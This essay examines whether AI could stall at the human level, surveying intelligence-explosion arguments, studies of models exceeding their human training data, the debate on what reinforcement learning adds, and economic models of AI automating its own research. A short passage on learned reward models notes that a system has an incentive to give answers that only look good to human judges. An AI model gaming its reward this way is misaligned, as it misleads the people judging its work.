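# Whether AI could reach the human level and stop there, and why it matters that we could understand it

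## The question and the terms it turns on

Human-level AI, or human-class AI, is an artificial system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as capable people do it. Superhuman AI clearly exceeds the best people across most intellectual work, not only in single tasks such as chess. People have speculated about both since the first computers, and many expected superhuman AI to follow human-level AI quickly. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this remark among the early statements of the idea.

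Many forecasts rest on a longer inference, which has four links:

1. Human-level AI arrives.
2. Superhuman AI follows soon afterwards.
3. People cannot understand superhuman AI.
4. History breaks: what happens from then on lies beyond anything people could foresee or make sense of.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next. The first two are about engineering, the third is about minds and computation, and the fourth is about societies, so evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

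### From human-level to superhuman

The statistician I. J. Good stated the second link in its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

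This argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses everyone. It gives no reason to expect quick progress from a machine that equals people to the first one that surpasses them, which is where a stall would occur. (A stall is a marked slowing of improvement near the human level, whether or not improvement ever stops completely.) An earlier piece, Good (1962), does address this step, but only by guessing that whoever could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small further percentage of the money. On that guess, the difference between an ordinary person and a genius, which looks enormous to people, would add little to the cost of the machine.

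*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, restates the argument in steps so that an opponent has to say which one fails. It defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Speed alone does not count as intelligence under these definitions. The paper does define its terms, although Massimo Pigliucci complained in an essay on the IEET website that Chalmers refused to define them when he gave the argument as a talk. Three premises lead to AI++, each qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

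The equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long, which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries. His first argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that such an emulation would be an AI. His second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought, so designers with forethought should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour throughout, which lets him set aside the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything.

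The extension premise holds that AI will lead to AI+ within decades. It depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He expects machine learning to be extendible, since its users can improve the learning algorithm and prolong the learning. Brain emulation is an exception, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent, and some other method has to take over. An opponent could also argue that humans already stand at a limit of possible intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards, or that the human capacity to create intelligence happens to stop at the human level. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities very plausible in advance, but he does not claim to have ruled them out.

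The amplification premise, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's argument as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is AI₁, its maker is AI₀, and δ is the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If each system can make a successor δ times as intelligent as itself, the series AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and so on will eventually exceed any given level of intelligence. The key assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

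If intelligence grows by a steady 10 percent per generation, it increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if each gain is half the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, even though every machine builds a better successor.

### What could block the explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. The structural ones are the limits and diminishing returns already described, together with "failure of takeoff", where higher intelligence is possible but humans are not at a point from which they can create it. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper bound, and diminishing returns worry him more. He replies that small differences in design ability already have large effects among people, since Turing's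 work led to the computer and an average person's led to nothing of importance. That comparison shows that talent greatly affects what people design, but the proportionality thesis also requires that the next improvement in intelligence be as easy to find as the last one, which the comparison does not show.

A correlation obstacle arises if increasing a self-amplifying ability does little to increase other abilities. Programming ability might grow explosively while the ability to solve scientific or political problems barely improves. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which can be situational or motivational. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters arise when people lose the wish to build such systems or prevent each other from building them, or when an AI+ declines to create a successor. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters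 the most likely to stop the process.

The argument ends at AI++, the end of the second link. Chalmers distinguishes the "core" sense of the word singularity, an intelligence explosion, from a loose sense in which technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. He argues only for a singularity in the core sense. Good moved directly from the core sense to the loose one. In a passage on organism.earth's page of quotations from Good, he wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", and thought it more probable than not that this would begin within the twentieth century.

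### Faster, more numerous, or better

"Superhuman" runs together several ways of beating people. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence is a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters, a definition that Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes along with Bostrom's three subtypes. Each subtype corresponds to a different advantage:

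- A speed advantage is thinking as people do, but faster.
- A collective advantage is thinking as people do, but in many copies.
- A quality advantage is having better thoughts than people have at any speed. Bostrom's illustration is the nonhuman animals that never acquire human abilities, however intensely human instructors train them.

Faster workers and more workers are not interchangeable, because adding workers helps most when a task can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one.

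Anything that runs on computers can easily gain both advantages. According to the same notes, which give Bostrom's figures, digital components work about ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster, and anyone with the hardware can duplicate software at will. These speeds are for individual components, and a machine may need a great many operations for one step of thought, so they do not translate directly into speed of thinking. Quality has no comparable figure, and *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is not obvious what multiplying quality by some factor would mean.

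Bostrom also thinks that each of the three forms could eventually create the other two, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in what they can do directly. If he is right, many fast minds of human quality would eventually build better ones, and any stall in quality would be temporary. That depends on how much progress additional researchers would make, which we can't work out from the definitions.

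Whether progress has stalled at the human level can depend on whose definitions are used. A system that thought like a capable engineer, but a thousand times faster and in ten thousand copies, would still be only AI by Chalmers's definitions, because he excludes speed. It might already be a superintelligence by Bostrom's.

### Three things people might fail to understand

The word "understand" in the third link is similarly loose. People might fail to understand a machine's results, its inner workings, or the course of events it causes.

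A result is something such as a proof, a drug or a circuit design. Understanding a result means seeing that it works and why, which can be much easier than finding it. For example, students regularly follow proofs that they could not have discovered themselves.

Inner workings are the processes that produced the result. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do in tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. An intelligence can be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar. Their example is a program that labels pictures, which may agree with people on almost every picture and then fail on one that someone has altered too slightly for a human eye to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found experimentally that such programs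 were responding consistently to features of the data that people cannot see. Critics had taken the failures as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. With some work, researchers were able to find out what the inner process was doing even though it was foreign to people.

Predicting the course of events is a separate matter from understanding the machine. People regularly fail to foresee what other people with ordinary minds bring about, such as a market crash. The fourth link could therefore hold even if the third failed. It could also fail while the third held, if nobody could follow a machine's workings but its job let it change very little.

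Each of the three also has two standards. Something is comprehensible in principle if a person could follow the reasoning given unlimited time and writing materials, and comprehensible in practice if people can follow it soon enough to act on it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that people could understand machine minds, if only in extreme slow motion. His argument concerns the first standard, and because it covers machines above the human level, it applies all the more to human-level ones.

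Good seems to have counted on the second standard. In his best-known sentence, he calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the sentence in full. Docility would be little use unless people could understand in time what the machine told them.

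### Why "exactly human-level" is an unstable description

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people stop counting a skill as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess. They think it is unprincipled because it measures intelligence by whatever one species happens to be good at. The vagueness matters most for whether AI could stall at the human level. Placing a machine on a single scale with people would require listing the kinds of task, giving each a weight and combining the scores, and there is no correct way to choose the weights.

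Suppose a capable person scores 1 on every task, and an AI system scores 8 in recalling text, 2 in programming, and 0.5 each in planning a long project and in making sense of a cluttered room. If the four scores count equally, the system's average is 1.4, well above the human level (using the geometric mean, which suits ratios). If planning and vision count double, the average is exactly 1, and if they count triple, it falls to 0.84, though the system's abilities haven't changed. A claim that AI has stopped at the human level may therefore depend more on how the forecaster weights the tasks than on what the system can do.

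One could avoid weights by calling a system human-level only when its weakest important ability reaches 1. Planning and vision must double to get there, while recall and programming already stand at 8 and 2 and may improve further in the meantime. Unless all its abilities reach the human level at the same time, a system that has just met this definition is already well past people in most things.

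Real AI systems have uneven abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for systems that are superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that sometimes mix superhuman insight with odd errors in a single domain. They note that language models score above the human average on IQ tests. No sensible person concludes from this that human-level AI has arrived, because the tests may not indicate the same other abilities in a machine that they do in a person. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they extend, observes that engineers would have to "dumb down" a chatbot's strengths as well as repair its weaknesses to make it match a normal human.

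Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that AI systems will probably never pass through a phase of being humanlike overall, and that people will probably keep some strengths for as long as the architectures differ. This is a problem for the concept of superintelligence as well as for human-level AI. They point out that if intelligence has no single scale, then intelligence itself cannot grow exponentially. Steven Pinker's objection to the concept of superintelligence starts from a similar premise.

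Chalmers anticipated this point. His argument for an intelligence explosion also works without a general measure of intelligence, provided that one specific capacity amplifies itself (he suggests programming ability) and that other capacities people care about rise with it. Strange intelligence therefore does not refute the argument, but it makes the correlation obstacle more serious, because its abilities often do not rise together.

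### The kind of stall that remains possible

The quality of AI thinking could stop improving at a different level for each ability, with the abilities that matter most for research ending up close to the best human performance. This is a serious possibility, and uneven abilities are not evidence against it, because they can stop improving just as even ones can. It is not a serious possibility that AI will match people at everything and then stop, while working only at human speed and existing only in human numbers.

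Such a stall would leave the other two advantages in place. Whoever has one human-level system can run as many copies as the hardware allows, from the first day. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, lists advantages that require no gain in intelligence: the copies would not tire or fall ill, they might share memories directly, and a team could clone any expert its project was waiting on. The essay offers a guess, not based on measurements, that together these might make AI systems several times more productive than people of equal intelligence and experience.

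Speed can also increase without any increase in intelligence. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" that is logically independent of the intelligence explosion. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version, the designers never become cleverer, but computing speed doubles with every two years of work as they experience them. Once the designers are machines, they speed up too, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physics would cut the series short, and Yudkowsky later gave up the argument.

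AI that reached the human level would exceed it in speed and numbers at once or very soon. Whether AI could stop at the human level in quality is an open question, and much depends on whether Bostrom is right that enough fast, ordinary minds would eventually produce better ones. If they did not, people could follow any single piece of the machines' reasoning, given time, but might still be unable to keep up with all of it.

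The fourth link also holds in a weaker form. A disruption is a large and fast change that people can still explain and partly forecast with the concepts they have. A discontinuity is a break from the earlier trend, and in the strong sense a point beyond which people could not follow events at all. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and expected that without them there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Millions of tireless minds of human quality could make that glut a very large disruption, even if a person could follow any thought they had.

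## Whether learning from human work holds a system at the human level

A common argument that the quality of AI thinking will stall near the human level is that language models learn from text people wrote, and copying people seems unlikely to produce anything better than people. The argument holds in one narrow case, and that case shows how real systems can get around this limit.

### What a language model learns to do

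Developers split an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this across the whole text. To write something new, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

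This procedure rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were right. If 70 percent of the people who answer some question in the training text get it right, a model minimizes its penalty by giving the right answer a probability of 70 percent. A model that was certain of the right answer would incur a huge penalty whenever a person got it wrong.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned this into a proof. If several experts produced the training data, each item came from an expert picked at random, and the model learns the data perfectly, then its probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score on any task is therefore the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Under these conditions, the ceiling is lower than people usually suppose, because the model only matches the average expert.

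### Averaging and combining

The proof assumes that the software draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model learned. A setting called the temperature can change those probabilities. At temperature 1 the software uses them as they are, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. In the example above, a model run near 0 would give the right answer almost every time, because that answer is the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling this way amounts to taking a majority vote among the people who produced the data.

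A majority vote can be right more often than any of the individual voters. If three independent experts are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such experts, it is right 92.2 percent of the time. The gain depends on independence, since experts who all make the same mistake will vote for it.

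Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on written records of games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models received the moves and results as plain text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of strength, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

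At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1000 model was rated almost 500 points above the best players in its data, and under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead would score over 90 percent against them. Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. This fits the voting explanation, since weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

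The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked variety, because moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating cutoffs. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If so, 1500-rated players mostly share the same weaknesses, and a majority vote among their moves will not correct them. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not.

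Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways in which a model could outdo its sources. They invented facts about fictional entities, so that no model could have seen them before, and generated training text from simulated experts who each knew some of the facts. A model trained on text from 100 experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly, even when each expert had only 20 percent of the facts right. This works because the experts make different mistakes, so the correct answer is usually the most common one in the training text.

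The experts could also specialise. Even when each knew only 1 percent of the facts, the model scored almost perfectly, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Chatbots already exceed every individual in breadth of knowledge. Abreu and colleagues give the example of one that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well.

Their hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts known to different experts (as if one person knew who wrote a book and another knew where that author was born). The model answered 34 percent of these correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing shortcut, and over 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. Much scientific work combines known results, so a system that had read everything and could combine it reliably might outdo any single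 scientist without inventing a method. But Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", and a system would need to discover new skills to go far beyond what people collectively know how to do.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to describe this training as imitation. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can easily produce a line by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a system predicting the primes from their product has to factor it, which is impractical when the primes are large.

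Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. A scientist writing a paper records how the experiment came out, while a predictor has to work out the result in advance. A writer may spend days on a page, while the model has a fixed number of steps for each token. Predicting a person's mistakes is also harder than making them. An actress who could foresee and act out exactly the mistakes a person would make need not be as error-prone as that person.

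Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Readers of the essay objected that this compares a task with a level of performance. The tasks people face also reward ability beyond the human level, and a particular system won't necessarily acquire superhuman ability just because its task rewards it. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models can't factor large numbers. Defenders replied that the essay was only meant to refute the claim that prediction stops rewarding improvement at the human level. He seems to be right on that narrower point.

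His argument is compatible with the proof by Zhang and colleagues. The proof limits how well a model plays when it continues a game as its players would have, but not what the model must work out to do so. A perfect predictor of weak players would detect that a blunder was coming and then play it. The chess models did develop something of this kind, with internal states that separated decided positions from open ones, although nobody had given them the rules. An ability that shows up only in predictions of other people's mistakes is not much use, so developers need a way to train for success directly.

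### Rewards in place of examples

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, has had its best-known successes in games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than the best earlier chess programs. It was rewarded for winning, which doesn't depend on how well people play.

David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalised the lesson in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that progress from human data was approaching a limit in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that this data does not contain new theorems and technologies. They expected AI systems to improve mainly by acting and observing the consequences.

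For language models, the usual version relies on problems whose answers a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the possible sources of reward. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. In the simplest form of GRPO, a common method, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

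The reward does not limit the model to the human level. But the model learned to make its attempts from human text, so the attempts themselves might still limit it to that level.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose the original, or base, model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but 256 attempts will include a success 99.4 percent of the time. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should lead when k is 1, and its lead should disappear when k is large.

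In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the base models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did. During one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. In another comparison, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

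With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved least often, so lucky guesses explain little of its success there. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written-out reasoning, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

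Several replies dispute the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better with the best of two attempts than its base model with the best of sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a small number, since the base models in the earlier study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

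In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models 256 attempts at each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the share of problems solved at least once (pass@256) about flat, at −0.5 percentage points on average, while their curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, 226 became solvable, though the totals imply that 38 previously solvable cases no longer were. The curriculum finds problems at the edge of the model's ability and adds a few solutions written by a teacher model before reinforcement learning starts. Because it uses those solutions, its success doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone extends the range of problems a model can solve, and it agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

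*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined what training usually adds by comparing twenty released models with the models they started from. It divided each gain into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5 percent held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

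*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) traces most of the gain from reinforcement learning to the few positions in a text where training changed which token the model prefers. Its method lets a base model write, but substitutes the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differ, at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Merely sharpening the base model's own probabilities did not consistently do so.

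So in ordinary training runs, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing ability more reliable. This limit need not be permanent. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with tiny language models in an invented puzzle world. There, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works. A good player tries the key twice and then switches. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could control how rarely a model would switch tools before reinforcement learning began.

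When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated beforehand, predicted which runs would succeed. A run had even odds of success when that number was about 35. With four to eight times as much training on the 1-in-232 case, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, close to the predicted 15.1.

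If that threshold applied to a solution that a base model finds once in 10,000 attempts, training would need about 22,000 groups of 16 attempts to reach even odds. A company could run that many. A solution found once in a billion attempts would need about 100,000 times as many groups, which is impractical without some help. The threshold comes from a toy world and shifts with the training recipe, so these figures only illustrate how the number of groups grows as solutions get rarer.

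Partial credit can help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours the base model almost never produces if the reward is correct and "sufficiently dense", meaning that progress short of full success also affects the reward. Skills can also carry over. In the puzzle world, a successful run usually learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine rules at once, including one on which it had never tried that tool. Once a skill becomes common, it might make a harder one learnable. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when some of their attempts earn a reward.

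The distinction between reliability and new ability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a project has 300 steps that must all succeed. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about one project in five million, and no realistic amount of repeated sampling would reveal that it can. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish about three in four. In practice this is a new ability, even if the base model could already do every step.

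The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which do not include the systems that have produced results in research mathematics.

### Where no cheap check exists

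Everything in the last two sections depends on a checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and *SARL* (2026) refers to a "bottleneck of verifiability" where the truth is ambiguous. No program can determine whether a legal strategy is wise, a philosophical argument is sound, or a reform will do more good than harm over twenty years.

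Developers have substitutes, but these still depend on people. They can train a second model to predict which answers human judges prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The system can then become better than the judges at producing answers, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. But it has an incentive to give answers that only look good, and none to give answers whose merits the judges can't see. *Escaping the Verifier* proposes learning to reason from expert demonstrations instead. The limit that comes with human examples then applies again, as do the ways to exceed it by averaging and combining them.

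How long a check takes matters as much as whether one exists. A clinical trial is an excellent test of a drug, but it takes years, which is too slow for a method that needs thousands of attempts. A simulator could replace trials only to the extent that its predictions were accurate, and making them accurate takes real experiments.

A stall near the human level is therefore most plausible in work where judging success is slow, expensive or open to dispute, and least plausible where a program can test an answer in seconds. AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or a small model scores higher, but researchers may not know for years whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

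## What happens when AI systems do the research that improves them

If AI systems do AI research, a better system does more research, which leads to an even better system. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones take more work. Progress speeds up if the feedback loop outweighs this growing difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

### A model of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, introduce the problem with a toy example in which computing power never changes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two months its two papers have made the software efficient enough for the same computers to run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write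 in four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps doubling.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

In general, let the research returns, r, be the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. For quality to double once, that total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But research capacity has also doubled, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long.

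When r is below 1, progress slows but continues. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings still make the software roughly thirty times better in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson think may be similar to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from all causes, including more and better hardware. The twelfth doubling would come after a little over eight years and make the software about 4,000 times better than at the start.

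If r is 1.4, each doubling takes about 18 percent less time than the last: 25 days, then 20, then 17. If this continued, the infinite series of doublings would take about 5.6 months in total. Fixed hardware limits how much progress is possible, so r would have to fall before then, but progress would be extremely fast until it did.

Eth and Davidson count an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as running twice as many copies would. A thirtyfold improvement is therefore equivalent to having thirty times as many researchers, and need not mean that any of them thinks better. In this model, the feedback loop could keep accelerating and produce only a collective advantage, while the quality of thinking stalled near the human level.

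### Estimates of r

No AI system does all of its own research yet, so analysts estimate r from research by people, comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For computer vision, the research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

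Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. They first raise them to a range of about 1 to 4, because the data leave out improvements made after the main training run and improvements that give systems new abilities, each of which might double r. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period and may be partly responsible for the discoveries. The table shows how much depends on where in this last range the true value lies.

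| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings, if the first takes a month | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 31 months | never ends |
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 10 months | never ends |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | never ends |
| 1.4 | 18 percent shorter | 3.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 2.8 months | 3.4 months |

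Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, report estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it, and they consider the available measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. A reader of a later Forethought study, Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence. Anything more than a weak lean in either direction would be hard to defend with these numbers.

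### Whether researchers can replace computers

The downward adjustment for fixed hardware is the most disputed. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million new researchers with no additional computers might spend most of their time waiting to use the existing ones.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing power and labour start out equally important, and a laboratory increases its labour a thousandfold without adding computing power. If the elasticity is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If it is 0.5, effort at most doubles, and if it is 0, effort does not rise.

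Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in this period, so they could examine how strongly firms shifted from staff to computers in response. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make staff and computing good substitutes.

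Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that research needs experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. This brought the estimate to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a runaway loop would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed staff of people could also produce such a loop. They find that implausible.

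So the answer depends on which assumption is right, and the data don't show which one is. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, every year. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. However, the first estimate changed completely when they added the size of the largest models to the analysis, which should not have happened if its assumption had been correct.

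Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. This reply fails if experiments must keep up with the largest models, because better algorithms increase the effective size of those models just as much. It therefore depends on extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. OpenAI did this for certain properties of GPT-4, which it predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully and stop the uninformative ones early.

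People can also be a bottleneck as long as some research tasks still need them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the resulting limit on research capacity, which holds even with unlimited computing power. If people must still do a tenth of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, capacity can reach at most ten times what people alone would have. If tasks can partly substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit is a hundred times. The limit rises as the human share shrinks, and it disappears once AI can do all the work of human researchers, so this bottleneck would hold progress back only until then.

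### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test whether the loop could already sustain an acceleration without growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

The first number is the return to research, which plays the role of r. They set it at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. The second is how much more capable a model becomes when its algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and get about 6.5. The third is how much one more point on the index increases research productivity. This increase must be more than about 15 percent for the product of the three numbers to exceed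 1.

To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the time of the earlier model, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even if it is right, the gain is about 9 percent per point (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4).

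With these figures, the loop has roughly 60 percent of the strength needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. If every other input were held constant, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about a third longer than the last, much as in the case where r is 0.7. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the authors do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

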